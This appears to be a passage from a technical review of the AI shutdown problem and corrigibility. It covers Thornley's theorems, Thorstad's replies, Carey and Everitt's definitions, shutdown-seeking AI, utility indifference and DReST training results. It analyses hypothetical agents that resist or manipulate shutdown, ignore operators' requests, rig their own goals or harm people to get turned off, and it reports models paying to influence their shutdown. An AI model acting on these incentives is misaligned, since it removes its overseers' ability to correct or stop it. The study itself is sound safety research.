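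Unriggable learning can still be unsafe. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change its reward function so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the change. Armstrong's stricter rule from 2015 would exclude this, because the change alters the goal the agent has if the coin lands heads.

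A policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the process could select. An agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never follows such a policy. A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages would lead the agent to follow one.

For example, suppose that the banker's reward function gives 10 for banking and the doctor's gives 1 for medicine. Only the mother will say "banker", and asking her lowers the reward by 1 under both functions. The agent asks her and scores 9 by the banker's function. Asking the father would have allowed a higher score by either function, 10 instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine. But the agent would then have had the doctor's function, by which it could score only 1.

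Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on this problem in a small grid, where money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The right career is the one the mother would name. An agent that asks nobody keeps giving the two careers equal weight.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Score by the goal it ends with | Score by the right goal | Score of the counterfactual agent |
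|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the middle row, it can predict that asking would make it a doctor, so it doesn't ask. The agent that avoids an honest "B" to keep running fails in the same way.

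The counterfactual agent pursues the goal it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, which here is to go straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope an hour later if they hadn't switched the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what people would have written. This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

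The method requires a workable definition of the default policy and of what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. The agent then has a reason to influence the changes people make. Designers who want to prevent this have to settle much of the learning rule in advance, when they know least about its flaws.

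Armstrong's 2015 paper offers another approach. It adapts utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's utility so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing shutdown. When the agent changes goals, an adjustment to its utility cancels the expected gain or loss. An agent that expects 10 from serving A and 3 from serving B would get 7 for switching to B, so it has no reason to seek or prevent the change. But it will also sacrifice anything its later goal might value for a tiny gain under its present one.

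### Shutting down to stop a later self

An agent that judges its options by its current goal may also shut down to keep a later version of itself from acting on a different goal. In an example constructed from the stopping rule, an agent expects a value of 10 from serving goal A, but its operators are about to give it goal B. With goal B, it will use up resources that A needs, which is worth −6 by goal A. The agent can accept the change for −6, prevent it for $10-c$, where $c$ is the value lost by preventing it, or shut down for 0. It shuts down only if it can't prevent the change or if $c$ is more than 10.

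If the change is uncertain and the agent can't affect it, staying on is worth $10(1-q)-6q=10-16q$, where $q$ is the probability of the change. Shutting down is better once $q$ exceeds 0.625. An agent with useful work to finish would do that first and shut down just before the change.

A change of goal gives the agent a reason to shut down only if its later self would do harm by its current standard, rather than just fail to help. In the original example, serving the wrong goal yields 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer being off. Shutdown must also prevent the harm. If the operators would restart the system with goal B, being off is worth −6 as well, and the agent gains nothing. Shutting down to prevent a change of goal is the same kind of commitment as shutting down for fear of a fault, except that the agent treats its operators' correction as the fault.

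An agent that uses its later goal has no reason to stop its later self, because it expects to approve of what it will be doing then. A fixed-target agent also has no reason to stop a later self that will only be better informed, but it would prevent an update that it expected to be misleading. In the original example, if someone planned to send it a false "B" message, serving B would be worth 1.5 instead of 5, so the agent would try to avoid the message.

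### When people's goals change as well

A fixed target also assumes that people's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets an AI system's actions change the preferences it is supposed to serve. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one, which gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. A system that adds up his rewards as he experiences them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that evaluates outcomes using only his final preferences will convert him even if it plans just one step ahead.

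Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking the theories. But if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him a believer, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. In an example taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system serving his original ambition pushes him into that life, which changes his preferences so that he wants to leave it.

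Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Their most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing, judged by every preference the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is inaction. The same rule would stop the agent in the worked example when running is worth 10 under A and −2 under B. This kind of pause doesn't depend on the agent's posterior, because the rule would require it however unlikely B was.

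### Adding up present and future goals

The philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes that an agent should give weight to both its present and its future goals. He adapts a theory from Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), in which a person whose values may change maximises a weighted average of the utilities of their present and future selves.

In Goldstein's example, an AI has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. If it keeps this goal, it will make 500 more, for a total value of 1,000. People offer it a new goal under which each staple is worth 10, and if it accepts, it will make 500 staples instead. That future is worth only 500 under its present goal, so a standard agent refuses. Under the new goal, it is worth 5,000. An agent that gives the two goals equal weight values it at the average, 2,750, which is more than 1,000, so it accepts. This works for any initial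 goal, and the agent doesn't have to be uncertain about what people want.

Goldstein sets two conditions for an agent to accept a new goal. The agent must trust people to install the goal they promise, and the new goal must be "sweetened", meaning that it assigns more utility than the old one to work of similar difficulty. In the worked example, an agent that expects a utility of 10 from serving A and places no value on being off would accept a new goal of being off only if it assigned that state a utility of more than 20.

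The method depends on the units in which the designers write each goal. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten normally leaves its choices unchanged, but here it can change whether the agent accepts a new goal. Designers can therefore choose units that make correction attractive. However, Goldstein acknowledges that the agent would also have a reason to rewrite its goal so that each paperclip counted for 10, or to manipulate people into rewriting it.

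One of his remedies, which also comes from Pettigrew, is to give less weight to a future goal the more it differs from the present one or the more generous it is. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the paperclip goal and $X$ is what the new goal assigns to the 500 staples, the agent is indifferent when

$$1000=500\lambda+(1-\lambda)X.$$

This gives the present goal a weight of about 0.89 for $X=5{,}000$ and about 0.99 for $X=50{,}000$. Goldstein presents this as a way to remove the incentive for reward hacking, but it also removes the incentive to accept correction. The agent again has a reason to seek the change if the present goal gets slightly less weight, and a reason to resist it if that goal gets slightly more. Reducing the weight of very different goals has another drawback, because designers would need to install such goals if the original one were badly wrong.

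His other remedy depends on effort, measured for instance by the amount of computation an action uses. The agent considers its future goals when it evaluates low-effort actions, but judges high-effort ones only by its present goal. Accepting an offer from its operators takes little effort, whereas a long campaign to manipulate them takes a lot. Goldstein accepts that this fails if the agent can easily rewrite itself. An agent might also make many small attempts at manipulation, each below the effort threshold, so he suggests limiting how much it can gain from a new goal. People would still have to keep unauthorised changes difficult, and a more capable agent may need less effort to make them.

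## Whether an agent that shuts itself down is corrigible

Suppose the agent in the worked example sees a warning, concludes that running is worth −8 and switches itself off. Researchers disagree about whether a designer should welcome this. Nate Soares and colleagues, who posed the shutdown problem in 2015, want people to control the off switch, so the agent should neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown. The philosopher David Thorstad doesn't assume that an agent does anything wrong by encouraging its own shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic.

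Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, takes the stricter view. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The ban on causing the pressing matters because an agent that turns itself off takes the decision away from people, just as one that disables the button does. It may also mislead people into pressing the button. And shutdown itself can do damage; Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the example of a system in charge of an electricity network.

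### Any preference about the button is enough

Thornley's main theorem concerns a moment when the agent can influence the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects someone to press it with probability $g$. It can instead try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to $f$, or try to cause the press, which raises the probability to $h$. The agent then either shuts down at once or carries on. Its choice about the button affects how likely each of these outcomes is, but not what happens after either one.

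For an agent that maximises expected utility, the result takes one line. Let $V_{\text{on}}$ be the value of carrying on, $V_{\text{off}}$ the value of being off and $q$ the probability of a press. The agent's prospects are worth

$$V_{\text{on}}-q\,(V_{\text{on}}-V_{\text{off}}).$$

If carrying on is better than being off, this falls as $q$ rises, so the agent prevents the button from being pressed. If being off is better, the agent causes the button to be pressed.

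Thornley proves the same result for a wider class of agents, using six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges its actions by what it predicts will follow.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind having more of the chance of one and less of the other.
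- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

An agent that meets these conditions reliably prevents the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and causes it to be pressed if it prefers to be off. The strength of the preference doesn't matter, because the agent loses nothing by tampering with the button in this setting.

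In the worked example, suppose that the probability of a press is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on what the agent does, and that running is the agent's only option while it is on.

| | Prevent | Leave alone | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news (running is worth +4) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| After a warning (running is worth −8) | −7.2 | −4.0 | −0.8 |

The warning makes an agent that was protecting itself from the button press it instead. The agent has no preference only when the probability that its goal is right is exactly 2/3, and the next piece of evidence will move that probability away from 2/3.

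The agent presses the button here because it has nothing else to do while on. If it can idle and take two more looks, staying on after the warning is worth 1.32, as calculated earlier, and being off is worth 0. The agent will then protect itself from the button even though it has lost confidence in its plan. It will press the button only if it has another reason to prefer shutdown, such as the utility it loses by idling or doubts about its own reliability.

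Designers might hope to build an agent that is indifferent to shutdown more often. Thornley's second theorem explains why this is hard. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it may have a short or a long life in which it discovers between zero and five of them. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. If it can also rank any two prospects, or count them as equally good, each short life can tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 possible pairs, at most six are ties, so in at least 30 the agent has a preference about when it shuts down. (Thornley's own design proposal gives up the assumption that the agent can rank every pair.)

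Tampering usually requires an agent to give something up, but Thornley's third theorem shows that this deters agents less the more patient they are. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. If it is also indifferent between spending a day off and spending it on without discovering anything, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. An agent that prefers to be off will likewise make sacrifices to cause its own shutdown.

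Another option is to train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate the third assumption. Thornley doubts anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block access to the button might still argue people out of pressing it, or build a decoy. Even a general aversion to tampering might be too weak to stop the agent when it has a much larger opportunity than any it met in training.

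### When a request carries news

The theorem is compatible with the off-switch game, in which a robot that expects its plan to go well still does not disable its off switch. The two results seem to conflict, but they differ in what a press reveals. In the worked example, a human who never errs presses the button only if the goal is wrong, so leaving it to her is worth 8 at the outset, compared with 4 for disabling it and running.

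Thornley's setting excludes this case because he assumes that the agent's choice to disable the button doesn't change the value of running when nobody presses it. Here, disabling the button lowers that value from 10 to 4. A press in his setting is therefore like the lightning strike discussed earlier, which gives the robot no information about its plan. An agent that has already learned everything people know would also learn nothing from a press, so the theorem describes how an agent treats its button once it has no informational reason to defer.

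Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that people would normally give the agent new information before it had to choose. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers eating it to dropping it, but if Thorstad says to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Thorstad thinks that the theorem describes only the preferences an agent has when nobody has asked it for anything. He therefore adds an earlier step in which a human may request shutdown and the agent updates on the request.

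A shutdown request is a credible sign that continuing to run could be catastrophic, and Thorstad expects many agents to prefer shutdown after receiving one. He gives no figures, but the effect could be large. Suppose running is worth 4 when it is safe, but the agent sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. It expects people to request shutdown in 90 per cent of catastrophic cases and 5 per cent of safe ones. A request raises the probability of catastrophe to only 1.8 per cent, but that lowers the expected value of running to about −14. The agent should therefore shut down, even though the request is very probably a false alarm.

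This reply does not contradict the theorem. The request changes which outcome the agent prefers, and the theorem then implies that the agent will press its own button. Thorstad does not object to that. If an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, his version of the problem requires the agent to shut down on request and not to obstruct requests, but it does not forbid the agent to encourage shutdown.

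The argument makes assumptions about what the agent values and whom it trusts. The example shows how much depends on each:

- The agent has to care about the catastrophe. If it values a disaster for people at 0, running is still worth 3.9 after the request, and it resists.
- It has to trust that people's requests track danger. If it thinks that they request shutdown in more than about 23 per cent of safe cases, it carries on.
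- It can't be too sure of itself. If it starts with a probability of catastrophe of one in a million, running is still worth 3.98 after the request.

Thorstad acknowledges that his opponents could deny that agents will have the necessary concern or understanding, but he thinks they have to argue for this. An agent that doesn't always do what people want is still very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which is disobedient but won't eat him.

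Thorstad and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Thorstad asks whether the theorem supports the claim that AI threatens human existence, and it is fair to expect people who make that claim to defend its assumptions. Thornley asks how a designer could be sure that an agent won't tamper with its button. A designer who doesn't know whether the agent cares about people, or whether its prior is sound, can't get that assurance from Thorstad's argument. The update fails in the earlier examples of faulty reward functions and overconfident priors.

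Thorstad's second argument doesn't depend on the agent believing the request. An agent that respects people's wishes will distinguish between complying after a request and resisting after one, even if everything else turns out the same. It therefore violates Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't mind having tampered. Such an agent might shut down even when it was sure the request was a mistake, if it minded defying people more than losing 3.98. But it would rather not receive the request at all, so it has a reason to keep people from making it. An adequate definition of corrigibility therefore has to cover the agent's influence on the human as well as its response to her.

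### Stopping when it is right and stopping when told

Carey and Everitt provide definitions that do this. In their model, an AI system first makes a decision that may influence a human. The human then decides whether to ask for shutdown, and the system decides whether to comply. Let $U$ be her utility, with 0 as an acceptable level, and let $I$ be the information she has when she decides. Write $S=0$ for shutdown and $U_{S=0}$ for her utility if the system shuts down at that point.

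A system is **shutdown aligned** if it shuts down whenever, on her information, this would be better for her:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid I]<\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid I]\ \Rightarrow\ P(S=0\mid I)=1.$$

This definition doesn't mention her request. A system is **shutdown instructable** if it meets three other conditions:

- It is *obedient*, meaning that it is certain to shut down if she asks, whatever her reason.
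- It ensures that she is *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever, on her information, shutdown would be better. Deceiving her or withholding information could make her fail this test.
- It is *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would leave her with an expected utility of at least 0. Without this condition, a system could make itself so indispensable that she would never want to turn it off.

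Carey and Everitt prove that every instructable system is aligned. They also prove that the human's expected utility is at least 0 if the system is instructable, or if it is both aligned and cautious. A cautious aligned system must keep the human vigilant and follow her actual shutdown requests if it controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down, and can never rule out that shutdown is better when she requests it. These conditions hold in the off-switch game when the human never errs. If the system can tell that some of her requests are mistaken, it can ignore those requests and still be aligned.

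Neither definition treats shutting itself down as a fault in a system, even if it does so too often. Thornley would object that a system that is always off isn't pursuing any goal competently. Carey and Everitt judge a system by how it responds to a request it considers mistaken.

An agent may stop when its own evidence suggests that its goal is wrong, yet ignore a human's shutdown requests. In the worked example, the agent stops after a warning and runs if there is no warning. A human who cannot see the warning judges correctly 70 per cent of the time whether the goal is right, and she asks for shutdown when she thinks it is wrong. If there is no warning, the agent gives a probability of 0.9 that its goal is right. Her request lowers this only to 0.79, so the agent still runs. It also stops after a warning even if she approves of the goal, because her approval raises the probability only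 to 0.61. The table compares this agent with one that also stops after a warning but obeys every shutdown request.

| | The goal has a 0.8 chance of being right, as the agent believes | The true chance is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores her requests | 5.60 | −2.90 |
| Obeys her requests | 4.56 | 0.21 |

If the agent's prior is correct, the disobedient agent is shutdown aligned. Even when she thinks the goal is wrong, letting the agent continue is worth 2.7 given her information, because it will stop if it sees a warning. Obeying her would lose about 1. But if the true chance is 0.3, letting it continue when she objects is worth −5.4. It continues anyway, so it is no longer shutdown aligned. The obedient agent has the same mistaken prior, but it is instructable in both columns, so its value can't fall below 0.

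By these definitions, an agent that shuts itself down but overrules its operators is at best aligned and never instructable. It can be useful, and even better than an obedient agent, as long as its beliefs are accurate, but corrigibility was supposed to protect people when the agent's beliefs are wrong.

Carey and Everitt also show that shutdown alignment doesn't ensure human control. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates a user into giving the opposite of the instruction she would otherwise have given, and then does the opposite of what she says. It is shutdown aligned because it ends the conversation whenever she would really want that. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, it would give her a utility of −1, compared with 0 from shutdown. They prove that a system is obedient and ensures her vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown under every change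 in her values and behaviour that keeps her vigilant.

These guarantees depend on demanding conditions. The human has to be vigilant with certainty, and both vigilance and caution are defined in terms of her true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who knew that function could simply build a system to maximise it. They suggest approximating the conditions, for example by training systems to explain the consequences of their plans, but how close the approximation must be to ensure safety is an open question.

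### Making shutdown the goal

The agents considered so far shut down when their estimate of the value of running falls below the off value. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI system whose only final goal is to be off, so it wants to shut down no matter what it learns. Under Thornley's theorem, it would count as an agent that always tries to cause its shutdown.

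Such a system is useful only if people make shutdown hard to reach. In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, developers who are worried about hacking put the shutdown button in a safe that opens with cryptographic codes, and offer the system access in return for completing tasks. While the system can't hack, it does the tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off, so its goal of shutting down acts as a tripwire.

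Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages in giving a system the goal of shutting down. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computation falling below a threshold, and developers can reward a system for achieving it. The goal also gives the system little reason to keep gathering resources, because it can't do anything more once it has shut down. By contrast, a system that wants at least a thousand paperclips may make a million and still use more resources to check, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded.

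The best-known objection, which Goldstein and Robinson take from Soares and colleagues, is that the system will manipulate people into shutting it down. In an online draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson answered that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because it would only turn the system off. A commenter replied that people turn off systems that misbehave, so the system has an incentive to misbehave. Suppose that finishing its work would lead to shutdown with probability 0.7, and causing a frightening accident would do so with probability 0.95. A system whose only goal is to be shut down will cause the accident, however many people it hurts. The commenter saw no reason for it to stop at threats if real damage would make shutdown more likely.

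Another commenter thought this was no worse than the risk from any system whose goal depends on human behaviour, and suggested that people commit to shutting the system down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. The first commenter replied that a system that threatens people to get money for a staple factory risks being turned off, which would frustrate its goal. Turning the system off is the usual defence against a threat, but it gives a shutdown-seeking system what it demanded.

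The published paper takes the objection more seriously. It treats manipulation as a sign that developers have designed the system's environment badly, and argues that the shutdown goal lets them fail safely and try again. It also suggests a "slow shutdown" for systems that misbehave, in which people would reduce the system's computing power until it could barely function but leave it on, so that doing the work would get it shut down sooner than misbehaving would. This might remove the incentive to misbehave if the system believed people would carry it out. But they would have to refuse to turn off a system because it had done something dangerous, and the worse the harm, the harder that would be.

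Goldstein and Robinson also discuss harm that the system might do before it shuts down. It might disempower people first if it expected that a failed attempt to shut down would be its last. They think that it would do better just to try to shut down, since people might stop a takeover and could respond to one by letting the system turn itself off. In their notes, they also acknowledge that a system with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with many people, and that one that identified with all its copies might try to destroy the world to be sure that none survived.

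A shutdown-seeking system shuts down when asked, and it gives people strong reasons to ask. But if it harms people to get them to ask, shutting it down doesn't undo the harm, so it fails Carey and Everitt's condition of caution. By contrast, an agent that prefers to be off because it thinks it is harming people counts any harm it would do to bring about its shutdown as a loss, and would choose a harmless way to stop if it had one.

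It can also be unclear what counts as shutting down. A commenter on the draft asked what "itself" would mean for a system that runs as many short-lived processes, trains modified versions of its own model and sends work to outside servers. A co-author replied that, for agents that keep a written memory, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to it. That definition largely leaves out any other systems the agent has set running. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking system to build safe helpers, because it would have the same kind of safety concerns about them that human developers have about AI. But its own goal would give it reason to guard only against helpers that might interfere with its shutdown, not against those that might harm others.

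Goldstein and Robinson concede that their system "may not be especially corrigible", because it might resist people who tried to remove its shutdown goal. They think it would be safe without being corrigible in that sense. This depends on training giving it the right goal. In one failure they describe, a system that developers reward for pressing a shutdown button might come to care about pressing the button rather than about being off. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button from the shutdown mechanism so that it could keep pressing, and to resist anyone who tried to correct its goal.

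## Proposals that make shutdown independent of the agent's value estimates

An agent that stops when its estimate of the value of running falls is only as safe as that estimate. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a system whose designers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The system doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has an incentive to learn, but it will still resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent whose response to its shutdown button doesn't depend on how valuable it thinks running is.

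The proposals that followed mostly concern what happens when someone presses the button. The worked example is a harder test after the warning, when nobody has pressed it. The agent then estimates that running is worth −8, being off is worth 0, and staying on but idle for two more observations is worth 1.32.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong first proposed in a 2010 technical report, gives the agent exactly as much utility for being shut down as it would have expected from continuing to run. This amount has to change with the agent's estimate of the value of running. In the worked example, a fixed shutdown utility of 4 matches that value at the outset. After a warning, the agent expects less than 4 from running, so it presses the button. After silence, it expects 7, so it protects itself from the button.

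In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes a first action $a$, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is $U_N$, the normal utility function, if nobody presses. If someone does, its utility is $U_S+f(a)$, where $U_S$ rewards it for shutting down properly and $f$ is the compensating term:

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press},a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press},a].$$

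The first part adds the score the agent would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second part subtracts the score it expects from $U_S$, so it has no reason to cause one. Suppose that shutting down properly scores 1. Before a press, $f$ is $4-1=3$, so a press is worth $1+3=4$, the same as running. If running were worth 7, $f$ would be 6 and a press would also be worth 7. Once someone has pressed the button, nothing the agent does can change $f$, so the agent still does best by shutting down properly.

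Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will not give up any normal utility to change the probability that the button is pressed. But it also will not give up any to keep the button working. In their example, an agent is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. If adding a stop function would lower the value of the project by 0.01, the agent would leave it out, even if $U_S$ assigns −1,000 to a shutdown in which the machinery keeps moving.

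| | Value if nobody presses | $U_S$ if someone presses | Compensation $f$ | Value if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 3.99 | 1 | 2.99 | 3.99 |
| Without a stop function | 4.00 | −1,000 | 1,004 | 4.00 |

The agent leaves the function out to save 0.01, because the compensation grows to match the harm from the accident, however bad it would be. The same arithmetic applies when the agent could repair a broken button, build a successor that obeys shutdown orders, or preserve the shutdown code in its own program. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, draws the lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function" from a similar objection to Armstrong's original proposal, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein.

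The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, because it ranks its first actions by $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press},a]$. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses its button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, since 10 is more than the 5 it expects from watching.

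An indifferent agent in the worked example would do the same. Looking for a warning and then deciding for itself is worth 5.6 to the agent. If it first builds a device that presses the button whenever a warning appears, an unpressed button means that no warning came, so this plan is worth 7. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1.4 for the device, even though the device has no value under the normal utility function.

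A coin and a small arm are harmless, but an agent that can't reach its own button might arrange to do something destructive whenever its results are worse than expected, so that people press the button. Soares and colleagues think counterfactual reasoning might solve this. The agent would evaluate what would happen if the button stayed unpressed and the coin landed as it was going to anyway. Arbital describes such a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, and suggests that the agent might end up assigning almost no probability to the world it is actually in. The agent's lack of incentive to keep the button working looks harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation itself.

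Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had more success with a narrower problem, in which the agent can't modify itself, and so can't delete its own shutdown code, and people interrupt it by forcing it to do nothing for a few steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, calculates the value of a situation from the best action available there. Interruptions don't lower that value, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid them. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action actually taken next, so it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, though a small change prevents this.

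### Caring only about lives of the same length

Thornley's theorem implies that any preference about the button gives an agent a reason to tamper with it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents that lack such preferences. A trajectory is an agent's whole life until shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent can prefer one trajectory to another only if both have the same length.

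Under POST, the fact-finding agent from Thornley's second theorem prefers discovering five facts to four when both lives are short, and also when both are long. It has no preference between any short life and any long one, and adding a fact to one of them doesn't change that. This differs from counting the two lives as equally good, which the theorem rules out for most pairs.

In practice, an agent has to choose without knowing how long its life will be. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of different lengths. Suppose a short life is worth 2 and a long one 10, and the life will be short with probability 0.9. Blocking the button would reduce this probability to 0.1 but lower the value of either life by 1. An ordinary agent blocks the button, because its expected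 utility is $0.1\times1+0.9\times9=8.2$ if it does and $0.9\times2+0.1\times10=2.8$ if it doesn't. An agent with Neutrality+ leaves the button alone, because blocking lowers the value of both the short life and the long one. If blocking lowered neither value, this agent would have no reason to prefer either choice.

Rubi Hudson doubts in *Corrigibility Transformation* that POST makes an agent corrigible. Hudson objects that because a POST agent ignores the probabilities of different lengths of life, it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. If a command fails once in a million times, the agent keeps planning for the long life it would have in that one case.

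#### Training for it

Thornley and colleagues first tested a way to train such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. They used a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). Their agents moved around gridworlds, which are small maps made of squares, with coins and a button that delayed shutdown.

In a simplified version, the agent plays the same gridworld several times in a row. Each time, its reward is based on the share it collected of the coins available in a life of that length, and the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. With a discount of 0.9 per repeat, four perfect long lives earn $1+0.9+0.81+0.73=3.44$, whereas two perfect long lives and two perfect short ones earn $1+1+0.9+0.9=3.8$. The agent has no record of its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing between the lengths at random and then collecting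 as many coins as it can. The researchers count this random choice as a lack of preference between the lengths.

Two scores measure the result. If $P(l)$ is the probability that the agent's life has length $l$, $C$ is the number of coins it collects and $C^*_l$ is the most it could expect to collect in a life of length $l$, then

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l P(l)\log_2P(l),\qquad \text{Usefulness}=\sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\mid l]}{C^*_l}.$$

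If an agent has two possible lengths of life, choosing between them with equal probability gives the maximum Neutrality of 1, and always choosing the same one gives 0. Usefulness is 1 if the agent always collects as much as its length of life allows. The first agents learned to score well on both, but only in very simple settings.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to larger neural networks and language models. In gridworlds held back for testing, the DReST agents scored 11 per cent higher on Usefulness than agents trained with a conventional reward when both used PPO, and 18 per cent higher when both used A2C (PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms). A fine-tuned language model reached maximum Usefulness and nearly maximum Neutrality.

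The more informative test gave the language models a kind of problem that they had not met in training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. In one version of their write-up, Cullen and colleagues report these results:

| | Qwen, without DReST | Qwen, with DReST | Llama, without DReST | Llama, with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
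| Share of prompts on which influencing it is the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training almost eliminates paid interference with shutdown when users always take the model's most likely answer. But when users sample answers according to the model's probabilities, as they often do, Qwen still pays to interfere about three times in ten. An agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would never do so, so the training moved the models toward Neutrality+ without fully achieving it.

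Another version covers four models and uses a stricter comparison, against models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. Cullen and colleagues found that DReST lowered the share of answers that influenced shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when the model had little to gain from influencing it. Some of the change in behaviour therefore probably came from the DReST reward. All these models chose between stated options with stated downsides, whereas an agent working on a long task would have to recognise for itself that an action affects its shutdown.

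#### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad thinks this kind of training sacrifices too much. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying tax, they will be better off if they keep the money. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does the best it can with each length of life and ignores that it could get a longer one.

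In his example, a life lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button that delays shutdown. A conventional agent presses the button and collects both coins on the map. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, so if a short life yields 1 coin, it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the longer life yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, and its Usefulness score would still be perfect, because the score compares the agent only with others that live equally long.

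Thorstad concludes that the loss can grow without limit as the longer life becomes more valuable. This is true of the number of coins lost, but an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths never gives up more than half of what it could have had. The loss arises only where the agent controls its own shutdown. If people decide how long it runs, a neutral agent collects everything that the time allows. Some of the performance Thorstad counts as lost comes from delaying shutdown to earn more, which is the behavior the designers set out to remove.

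Thorstad's objection is stronger where nobody minds the agent extending its life. For example, a robot that gave no weight to the length of its life might have no reason to make a detour to its charger. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their Usefulness score differs from ordinary usefulness. He thinks that whether this "safety tax" is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in dangerous situations.

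### Ranking deference above the task

A simpler idea is to make an agent value obedience more than its work. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives an agent five separate utility functions, in this order:

1. **Deference.** The agent scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting for a human to approve it, −1 for acting without approval and −1 for switching itself off.
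2. **Access to the switch.** It loses utility if its move changes the probability that the off switch works.
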